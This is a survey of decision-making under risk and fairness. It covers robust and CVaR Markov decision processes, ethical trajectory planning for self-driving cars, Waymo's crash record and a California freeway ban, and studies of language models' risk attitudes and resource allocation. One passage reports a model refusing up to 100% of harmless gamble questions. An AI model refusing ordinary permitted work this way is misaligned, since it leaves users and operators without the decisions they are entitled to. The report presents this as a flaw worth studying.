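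Fairness in expectation can make large problems much easier to solve. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study platforms that coordinate many participants, such as taxi drivers. If the participants are identical, a program can take any policy and randomly shuffle the participants' labels before the policy starts. The average expected return stays the same, and each participant's expected return becomes equal to that average. The fairness measures they consider never rank equal shares below unequal shares with the same average. The platform can therefore maximize the average, together with its own reward, among policies that ignore participants' identities.

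Such a program only has to count how many participants are in each state. With 20 machines that can each be in three conditions, this reduces about 3.5 billion combinations to 231. Tu and colleagues tested the approach on machine replacement and on taxi pricing and relocation, using trip records from New York City. They report that it achieved better trade-offs between fairness and efficiency than existing methods did.

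But people with equal expected returns can still end up with very unequal results. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob does the task on both days. This policy gives them equal chances and scores 10 under CES, the same as taking turns, but one of them ends up bearing the whole burden.

### When the transition probabilities are ambiguous

In the two-night storm, the program relied on a 50% chance of high water after waiting. If the evidence supports only a range, the program can treat the problem as a robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition probabilities. The usual goal is to find the policy π with the highest worst-case return:

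max over π of [min over P of R(π, P)]

where R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π if the true probabilities are P. This applies the worst-case rule for ambiguity to a whole policy. The set might contain all probabilities within a certain distance of the observed frequencies, with a smaller distance for transitions that the operator has observed often.

Memory can be valuable here because it lets the program learn which probabilities are true. Grand-Clément gives an example that works like a pumping station with two switches, one that starts a pump and one that does nothing. Nobody knows which is which, and the program presses one at every second step. The best policy without memory picks a switch at random each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its worst-case return is about 2.4. A program that remembers the result of its first try can use the right switch from then on, which raises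 the worst-case return to about 4.3.

Finding the best robust policy is extremely hard in general. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for all cases is known, even for sets with a simple shape. Most researchers therefore assume rectangularity. In its strictest form, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains, an imaginary opponent picks the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. The program can then use a version of the Bellman equation that takes the worst case at each step:

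v(s) = max over a of [min over p of Σ p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′))]

where p ranges over the probabilities allowed for that state and action.

This assumption can make a program far too cautious. Suppose a storm will peak on either the first or the second night, but nobody knows which. Keeping the gates shut loses 10 homes on average on the night of the peak and none on the other, so the expected loss over the storm is 10 whichever night it peaks. If the opponent can choose separately for each night, the storm peaks twice and the expected loss is almost 20. The program would then open the gates, destroying 15 homes for certain, to avoid a double peak that everyone knows is impossible. Grand-Clément also covers sets that restrict the opponent, including one named after the saying that lightning does not strike twice. An operator who uses a rectangular set should at least check whether the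 worst case it implies could happen.

### Why a cautious plan can change halfway

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) causes a different problem in decisions that unfold over time. Suppose a storm has a 50% chance of arriving, according to a forecast. If it arrives, the program must make the usual choice between a 1% chance of losing 1,000 homes and a certain loss of 15. The program minimizes the average loss in the worst half of cases.

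| When the program evaluates its options | Keep the gates shut | Open the gates |
|---|---|---|
| Before it knows whether the storm will come | 10 | 15 |
| After the storm has arrived | 20 | 15 |

Before a storm arrives, the worst half of cases is all the cases with a storm. Keeping the gates shut would lose an average of 10 homes across those cases, so the program plans to keep them shut. Once the storm arrives, the worst half is only half of the storm cases. The 1% chance of a breach now gets twice the weight, so the program opens the gates. It departs from its plan even though the plan already allowed for the storm.

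One way to prevent this is to apply the original goal throughout and keep track of past losses, using a method Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published in 2011. The formula for CVaR takes a minimum over possible loss thresholds. For a fixed threshold, the program only has to minimize the expected loss beyond it, which is an ordinary problem if the state includes the losses so far. With a threshold of 20 homes, a program that has already lost 15 can lose 5 more before further losses count. The program solves the problem for different thresholds and keeps the one that gives the lowest CVaR. In the storm example the best threshold is 0, so the program minimizes the average loss and keeps the gates shut even after the storm arrives.

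*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes this running total as the information that keeps later choices consistent with the original goal. It serves the same purpose as the record of people's costs in ECS, since both criteria apply a curved function to a total. However, using the running total can make learning harder. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports that programs trained this way rarely get useful feedback, and that engineers often resort to improvised fixes such as capping rewards.

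*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that remembering a changing degree of caution instead of past losses works for evaluating a fixed policy but fails for finding the best one. Using this method in the example, the program would switch from the worst half of all cases to the whole set of storm cases once the storm arrives. The search for the best policy fails because the right degree of caution in a storm depends on how bad the other cases are, which depends on the policy the program is still trying to choose. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) analyses why methods based on this idea have failed.

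Nested risk measures are another fix, which applies CVaR again at every step. After the storm arrives, opening the gates scores 15 and keeping them shut scores 20, so the program plans from the start to open them. Its later choices then always match its plan, and it can use a version of the Bellman equation. But *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that nested measures are hard to interpret, and their values can depend on the order in which rewards arrive.

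Nested measures can also be much more cautious than they look. In the example, the planner chose to average losses over the worst half of cases, but the nested measure gives keeping the gates shut a score of 20, which is the average loss in the worst quarter. With a share of 5% at each of two steps, the weight on a disaster can grow up to 400-fold. For a storm with a clear beginning and end, keeping track of past losses is the better fix because the operator can still say in plain words how cautious the program is.

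A third approach starts with the policy and looks for a measure of risk that fits it. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows how to construct such a measure for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats. Under that measure, the program would never do better by departing from the policy. An operator could use this result to defend a policy against a charge of inconsistency, but not to justify choosing it over another, because the construction works for cautious and reckless policies alike.

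## Driving software and the distribution of danger on the road

A self-driving car constantly revises its path, and almost every revision moves a little danger from one person to another. A car that gives a cyclist more room comes closer to oncoming traffic. One that brakes hard for a pedestrian may cause the driver behind to hit it. Passengers have reason to prefer cars that protect them above everyone else, so manufacturers have a commercial motive to leave more of the danger to people outside the car.

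### How a planner estimates danger

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that distributes this danger by explicit rules. It repeats four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths and estimates how much danger each would pose to each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, according to how many basic requirements they meet.
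3. It calculates a cost for every path in the best level that contains any.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then starts again.

Engineers define a person's risk as the probability p of a collision multiplied by the harm H that the collision would do to them, which is an expected harm. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm is the chance of a serious injury, from 0 to 1, estimated by a statistical model of American crash reports. The model has separate versions for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

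The main input to the harm model is how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. If A and B collide at an angle α, with masses m and speeds v, the change for A is

Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Suppose a car of 1,500 kg travelling at 36 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 18 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by about 17 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h. The collision is therefore far more dangerous for the cyclist.

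Geisslinger and colleagues leave age, sex and property damage out of their model. They also decline to say whether death is worse than lifelong disability, so the model treats all injuries above the threshold alike.

### Total danger, equal shares and the worst-off

The cost of a path combines danger, speed and comfort. The part for danger is a weighted sum:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

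J_B is the average expected harm across all road users, a measure of total danger. J_E is the average difference in expected harm between pairs of road users. J_M is based on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, and J_R gives less weight to people responsible for the danger.

Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist closely, or leave plenty of room but come nearer to an oncoming car. It can also start wide and cut back in early. The table gives invented figures for the expected harms per 10 million manoeuvres. The worst possible crash is equally harmful on all three paths.

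| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average | Average difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Pass wide | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass wide, cut in early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A planner that scored options only by total danger would pass close and put all the danger on the cyclist. Adding the equality term with the same weight makes passing wide score better than passing close. But cutting in early scores better still, although it is worse for the cyclist and no better for anyone else. Hall and colleagues found the same fault in the Gini index when a program uses it alone. Giving equality less than half the weight of total danger prevents this fault, however many people are on the road. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests.

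Unlike ordinary maximin, their worst-off term ignores how likely the harm is. A possible crash might have a harm of 0.5, while the expected harms in the table are at most one in a million, so the term would far outweigh the others. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore raise the harm to a power γ. With γ = 20, a harm of 0.5 shrinks to about one in a million. The choice of γ largely determines whether unlikely but severe crashes dominate the car's decisions.

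The responsibility term makes the car count only part of the danger to someone who breaks a traffic rule, for example by stepping out in front of it on purpose. The car also gives slightly less weight to the danger faced by drivers of heavy vehicles, because they bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing an attacker. The term also seems harsh on children, who break rules without understanding them.

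Finally, the planner has a cap on acceptable danger. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the cap, the car stays behind them. The planner may exceed the cap only when no path meets the requirements, and then it ignores speed and comfort and only minimizes danger. Geisslinger and colleagues propose no figure for the cap and want society to set it. A cap on single manoeuvres would still not limit the total danger to a cyclist whom hundreds of such cars overtake every week.

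### What the simulations found

The researchers compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. The "ethical" planner used their formula, the "selfish" one minimized only the danger to its own car, and the "standard" one did not consider danger. The researchers left the responsibility term out of the ethical planner because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

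Most of the danger values were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered danger reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own passengers to about as much danger as the selfish one did, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The researchers describe this as shifting a little danger to the car, with a larger benefit to people outside it. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more danger than the car's occupants, because a crash hurts them more.

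This result is partly circular, since the researchers measured danger with the same model that the planner used to minimize it. The simulated crashes are a more independent test, and they gave weaker support. The ethical and selfish planners led to similar total harm to road users outside the car, but there were few crashes, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

### From dilemmas to ordinary driving

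Much early debate about self-driving cars concerned versions of the trolley problem, such as whether a car with failed brakes should hit one person or five. Poszler, one of the planner's designers, explains in European Scientist's *Safer algorithm for self drive cars* that traditional ethical theories could not resolve many situations because no option respected every principle. Working with probabilities allows finer judgements and also covers the many ordinary manoeuvres in which nobody is likely to get hurt but somebody has to bear the remaining danger.

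Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) also raised questions of fairness in everyday driving. One wanted cars to adjust how they merge and how they cross junctions to protect both their occupants and vulnerable people outside. Another warned that lanes reserved for automated cars would exclude people who can't afford one.

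This approach is more useful to engineers than the trolley problem, but it doesn't remove the hard choices. If every path leads to a probable crash, the planner still has to rank the people it might hit, and the weights determine that ranking. In Thoma's lane-changing case, all the probabilities were known and very small, yet people could disagree about what the car should do. The formula also leaves out the benefits of a journey, which go to the passenger and not to a pedestrian who may face the same danger.

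### The danger from other people's point of view

Later work has questioned both the weights and the estimates of danger. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) argues that cars should do more than react once a rare emergency has begun. The paper also describes an earlier planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces the danger to each in that order. Such a planner needs no weights, but it accepts any increase in danger to people lower in the ranking in exchange for the slightest reduction for those above them.

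Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger and colleagues estimate danger using only the information available to the car. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict exactly where both vehicles will be, while the other driver is unaware of the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore have the car estimate how well other road users can predict its movements, and calculate the danger from their perspective as well.

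A simulation study tested three planners in 683 scenes. An egoistic planner minimized the danger as seen from the car, an altruistic one minimized it as seen by others, and a collective one minimized the average of the two. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two let it pass first. In a merging scene, the collective car took a narrow gap if others could predict its movements well. Otherwise, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back.

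Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner exposed its own car to 7.5% to 8.7% more danger and reduced the danger to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. It slowed the car very little. In the T-junction scenes, the car covered about 52 metres on average under either planner. The altruistic planner did worst overall, because it exposed its own car to much more danger without consistently reducing the danger to others much further.

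These figures are estimates of danger, not counts of crashes. The other vehicles again did not react, and 547 of the 683 scenes were T-junctions. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had no good model of what other drivers can predict, so they set that uncertainty by hand at three levels. Part of the improvement may come from the car surprising people less often, even when its path would have been safe anyway. Surprise can cause real crashes if it makes a driver swerve, but a simulation in which nobody reacts can't show how often that happens.

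### What public standards require

Public bodies have set standards for automated driving without prescribing a formula. Germany's ethics commission said in 2017 that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises to do less harm than human drivers. Under the commission's rules, software facing an unavoidable crash may not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition, or sacrifice people who had no part in creating the danger. The rules also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but they allow programming that reduces the number of injuries in general. A planner that minimizes total danger is permissible only under that exception.

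The European Commission's expert group issued 20 recommendations in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and wants pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. This goal concerns how protection is distributed, and it is hard to meet because a cyclist starts with far less protection than a person in a car.

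Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads become safer overall. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires systems to pose no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users and to cause no crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

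| Standard | Total danger | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Less harm than human drivers cause | No distinctions by personal features; no sacrifice of uninvolved people |
| European expert group, 2020 | Less physical harm on the roads | Similar protection for pedestrians and cyclists |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers; safer roads overall | No shares specified |
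| UN Regulation No. 157 | No unreasonable risk; no foreseeable and preventable crashes | Protects people inside and outside, but specifies no shares |

A system can meet a standard for total danger while making some people worse off. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while software injures 20 occupants and 25 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 55%, but pedestrian injuries rise by a quarter. Pedestrians would have grounds to object under the European demand for similar protection, but not under a test of overall road safety.

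### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas its analysis covers. They were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company counts every crash regardless of fault. Its human benchmark comes from police reports for the same areas, with injury crashes adjusted for the estimated 32% that go unreported.

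An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a large reduction. It counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two analyses differ on San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its best result in any city. The institute found only 35% fewer crashes there, against 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The analyses evidently count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is well supported,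 but the size of the reduction depends on which crashes are counted and which benchmark is used.

Waymo also publishes injury crashes by type, which helps to show who benefits:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
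| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up about 20% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, but about 13% of Waymo's, so the overall improvement does not make people outside cars less safe. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions.

Judging by airbag data, people in other vehicles appear to have gained less than Waymo's passengers. Compared with human-driven cars, crashes that opened the Waymo car's own airbags were 95% rarer, while crashes that opened only another vehicle's airbags were only about 50% rarer. One possible reason is that human drivers run into the back of Waymo's cars, since a frontal impact is more likely to set off airbags than one from behind. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures whether its cars brake in ways that surprise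 the drivers behind them.

Other questions about the remaining danger are also open:

- The analysis counts crashes by the worst injury to anyone involved, so it doesn't show how many people were hurt or which vehicle they were in. When Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, it was assuming one injured person for each crash avoided.
- A minor neck injury and a pedestrian's broken leg can each count as one injury crash. The breakdown by type doesn't separate serious injuries, and Waymo hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths reliably.
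- The categories don't show whether the pedestrians were children, older people or wheelchair users, or whether they lived in poorer neighbourhoods.
- The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo explains that nobody has good figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so a comparable crash rate for them is hard to calculate. These totals therefore can't establish that its cars meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

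### The freeway ban

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where California intervened in November 2026. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered areas where construction crews were working. Similar incidents had occurred in May.

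Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, which reports that safety problems had now halted the company's freeway service in California twice in 2026. Its cars kept driving on city streets.

The ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure, which covers different roads. But even a crash rate that included freeways might not have reflected this danger, because road workers are a small group and a car that drives into their work zone doesn't add to the count unless it hits one of them. The department acted on the danger the workers had faced, much as an ex ante view would recommend. Three cars entered the same closure, so a fault that looks minor in one car may expose the same crew to danger several times in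 a day.

The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults behind the incidents. Fewer crashes on city streets would not be enough to show that.

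## How language models handle risk, and how their attitude can be set

A language model's attitude to risk comes from training, and researchers have to infer it from the model's choices. With a driving planner, by contrast, engineers can look up how it weighs one person's danger against another's, because they write those weights into its code.

### Measuring the certainty equivalent

The usual method comes from experiments on people. Mikaelson and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offer a model either a sure number of tokens or a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of none. They vary the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, ask each version of the question 50 times and fit a curve to the answers:

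P(sure) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the sure amount and P(sure) is the probability that the model takes it. The curve crosses 50% at x = −a/b, which is the model's certainty equivalent.

The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates risk aversion. A perfectly risk-neutral model would have a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, because the sure amount rises in whole tokens. Such a model gambles when the sure amount is 9, and if it takes the sure amount at 10, where both options are worth the same on average, the fitted curve crosses halfway between 9 and 10.

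By this measure, OpenAI's full-size models have become less cautious. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as neutral. The smaller versions changed more erratically (the "mini" model went from 7.23 to 10.02 in one generation), but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutrality.

Newer models also give steadier answers. When GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6 repeats the test, its certainty equivalent typically varies by less than 0.04 tokens. Claude Opus 5's typically varies by 0.31 tokens, and it moves by almost 1.5 tokens when the model sees the sure amounts together instead of separately. Opus 5 is therefore the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues at one point call it "substantially more stable" than the others.

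Even when a model's answer is steady, we can infer little from it about how the model treats other odds. Suppose a model values every token equally and follows Buchak's risk-weighted formula. A certainty equivalent of 7.57 then means it treats a 50% chance of winning as if it were about 38%. It could treat a 99% chance as anything from 38% to 100%, because the formula only requires that the weight never falls as the probability rises. In the dam example, such a model could give a 1% chance of a breach any weight from 0 to 62%, and the decision changes at a weight of 1.5%. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and they recommend further tests with small chances of extreme results.

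### Models that calculate and models that hesitate

Models have moved towards risk neutrality, and Mikaelson and colleagues think this is because newer ones increasingly work out the expected value and act on it. Older models came closer to neutrality when they were shown all the sure amounts at once or explained their reasoning before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

The researchers also had two other models classify the explanations behind 13,538 choices that did not maximize expected value. Older models could usually do the arithmetic, but they more often chose against it because of details in the scenario. Among choices that did maximize expected value, the share of explanations that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model's explanation may not describe how it decided, so this is supporting evidence at best.

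Models that are risk-neutral about tokens aren't always risk-neutral about money. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times a given average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 was neutral at $10 but would give up about 8% of the average to avoid the gamble at $10 million. That share rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. A company that tried out a model on small investments could therefore find it more cautious with large ones.

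Realistic scenarios had little effect on most models, but Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen. In one scenario, a teachers' pension fund could earn a guaranteed 5.5% a year or take an even chance of 12% or 2%. In a version of this choice, Opus 5 wrote that the gamble had the higher average return but rejected it because a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. The test does not distinguish this kind of reason from a plain dislike of risk.

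GPT-5.6 and Gemini were also cautious about the pension fund, but they treated nearly every other scenario as an arithmetic problem. Mikaelson and colleagues found that legal and moral constraints had little effect on their choices. This is worrying in a program that acts for the public, because the number in the prompt is often only a proxy, like the open hours at Hvide Sande.

Wording matters less if the prompt states what a bad result would cause. When a low figure meant that a bridge would close or the authorities would seize a bank, rephrasing the question hardly changed the models' caution. Rephrasing changed it much more when the prompt left the model to decide why a low figure would be bad. An operator can therefore reduce the effect of wording by describing the consequences of failure in the instructions.

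Claude Opus 5.5 often gave no answer. It refused up to 100% of the time when the tokens were for itself, even if they bought nothing, and 69% of the time when they were for a person. In one scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without review, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. A safety filter returned these refusals without a reason, so they may have little to do with risk. They would still be a problem in a program that controls a flood gate, because a refusal leaves the gate where it is.

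### Choosing for oneself and for others

The test that changes who receives the tokens is the most relevant to a program that acts on behalf of others. The table gives certainty equivalents for eight models. The tokens had no value in the first three columns, but for the last column the researchers told the models that the person would receive $10 for each token. The figures in that column follow from the shifts that Mikaelson and colleagues report.

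| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a person | For a person, with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

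An assistant built on Opus 5 would accept a sure payment of about $79 on its user's behalf instead of a gamble worth $100 on average, while one built on GPT-5.6 would take the gamble unless the sure payment was close to $100. The user might never learn that the choice of model caused the difference.

The models were prompted to estimate what the person would prefer, which is a deferential rule in Thoma's sense. GPT-5.6 answered as if it were required to be risk neutral. Since most people in Holt and Laury's experiments were risk averse, its estimate is probably wrong for most users. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 at least err in the direction Buchak recommends when the person's attitude is unknown. But the experiment didn't compare any model's estimates with real people's choices, so it can't establish which model represents people best.

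Models also became more cautious about AI systems when the tokens had consequences for those systems. Some prompts said that more tokens would give the AI more computing power, and others said that more tokens would steer its future answers more strongly towards helpfulness. When the researchers attached a consequence of any kind, including money, 18 of the 20 reliable shifts were towards the sure amount. It is unclear whether the models treated any of these consequences as real.

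### One attitude or several

A model can act cautiously because it is risk-averse or because it overestimates the danger. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two causes. The researchers gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through unpredictable wind, judging how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money. Each model and person rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. They define a participant's risk attitude as the average decision across all levels of perceived danger.

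Sun and colleagues conclude that most models keep the same position relative to the others in every task. This is not strong evidence for a general trait, because it depends on leaving out one of the six models, Grok 4, which was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The other five models rank in the same order each time, but when Grok 4 is included, the drone ranking correlates only weakly with the others (0.33, which could easily be chance).

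The two studies are compatible, because a model can be more cautious than other models in every task and still become more cautious as the stakes rise. An operator may only need the ranking to choose between models, but to predict whether a program will open the flood gates, the operator needs to know how cautious it is in that situation.

The models also showed a much narrower range of attitudes to risk than the people did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training on feedback from many people, which could average out their differences. Some narrowing was likely anyway, since six models will usually span a smaller range than 100 people. If the explanation is right, though, no model will suit very cautious or very bold users by default.

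### Dividing things among a group

A model that allocates resources also has to decide who gets them. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there are few systematic studies of how models allocate public resources. It has four commercial models divide an imaginary social budget among twelve spending areas in Spain and Germany. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) uses participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how a city spends its money. It tests whether a model can infer residents' preferences from their own words, or from facts such as age, education and location.

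Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 smaller language models, which stood in for workers. Each task counts as a benefit to whoever receives it. The score multiplies equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini index of the tasks received, by output, measured as the number of successes divided by the cost. The researchers compared the models with some simple rules:

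| Who assigns the tasks | Equality | Output per cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.59 | 54 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5, the worst model | 0.42 | 44 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the most productive so far | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |

Both rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but the label doesn't fit well. If a task is worth the same to every worker, the workers' total benefit is the same however the model divides the tasks, so a utilitarian who cared only about the workers would be indifferent. The models seem to have favoured output, although none came close to the output achieved by the rule that picks productive workers.

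Part of the inequality may have arisen because the models saw only the three most recent rounds and could lose track of who had received what, although the feedback included the current Gini index. The models' allocations were also easy to influence. Threats or temptations in the prompt made the allocations more equal, and limiting the length of the model's answer made them less equal. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, an operator who wants equal shares can program the fewest-tasks rule directly, and residents can check it.

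In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge a share they have received. They used questions that 150 people had already answered, in which four pirates divide ten objects and the participant learns what each object is worth to them. The models matched the corresponding person's answers only 55% to 67% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Terra did worse than Phi-4, a much smaller model.

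The models favoured envy-free divisions, in which nobody would rather have another person's share, more strongly than people did. They were also much less tolerant of slightly weaker guarantees. When offered a chance to swap shares, they almost never accepted a swap that made them worse off to help someone else, though people sometimes did. A model that negotiates for someone could therefore reject a compromise that the person would have accepted.

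### Three ways to set the attitude

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three ways to give an agent its user's attitude to risk. The agent can imitate what the user has done, follow instructions, or learn from the user's choices between options.

Where records exist, imitation is the most convincing source because it relies on real decisions. For example, an investment agent could study its user's past trades. But records often don't show which alternatives the user considered, so the agent may infer that the user rejected an option they never noticed. Records also include the user's mistakes, which the user may not want the agent to repeat.

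Instructions are the simplest method, and they can have a large effect. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, short descriptions of their attitude to risk. The agents then searched for food at nine locations, with more food but more danger from a predator at the farther ones. Cautious agents were caught in about 15% of trials, neutral ones in 27% and bold ones in 58%. The researchers warn that a small change in such a description could accidentally make an agent dangerously bold.

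An instruction may also have less effect when agents have to decide together. Okada and colleagues paired the agents and sent each pair to the midpoint of its members' choices. Both members moved towards each other, but the cautious one moved further, whereas in human pairs the bold one did. Pairs of a cautious and a bold agent were caught in 42% of trials. After subtracting losses, they still ended up with about twice as much food per trial as cautious agents had alone, so the cautious agents did well on average. But someone who had asked for a cautious agent would have been exposed to far more danger than they wanted. The experiment used one older model, and newer ones may respond differently.

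People also have to know their own attitude to risk before they can describe it, and models tend to apply instructions too widely. Someone who asks for caution about retirement savings may not want the same caution about when to leave for the airport.

In preference modelling, the agent offers the user pairs of options and learns a function that predicts their choices, so the user doesn't have to describe their attitude to risk. A travel agent might offer one trip with a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, and another with a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so someone who prefers the first probably wants to avoid a 20-hour trip. The agent can then adjust the times until the user switches, as researchers do to find a certainty equivalent.

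The main difficulty is that measurements of people's risk aversion depend heavily on the method. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite studies in which people were much more risk averse when selling lotteries than when buying them. Different methods even give different rankings of who is more cautious, so there may be no single level of risk aversion for the agent to learn.

Hypothetical answers also predict real choices poorly. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they would actually receive the payoffs, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only if the money was real. An agent trained on imaginary choices would therefore tend to take more risk than its user would, especially when the stakes are high. Similarly, a model's certainty equivalent in a token game may not predict what it will do with a real account. An operator who matched a user to a model by comparing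 such answers would be relying on hypothetical measurements of both.

More training data of the same kind might not help much. Han and colleagues trained two models on people's fairness judgements and found that the models mostly learned to give the most common answer rather than reflect the range of opinion. A program like this that served a whole town would leave out the minority's view.

A cruder measure, asking people how willing they are to take risks in general, appears to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 people in Germany this question, and the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall attitude. Attitudes in different areas of life, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5, so a general answer is a useful starting point but leaves much unexplained.

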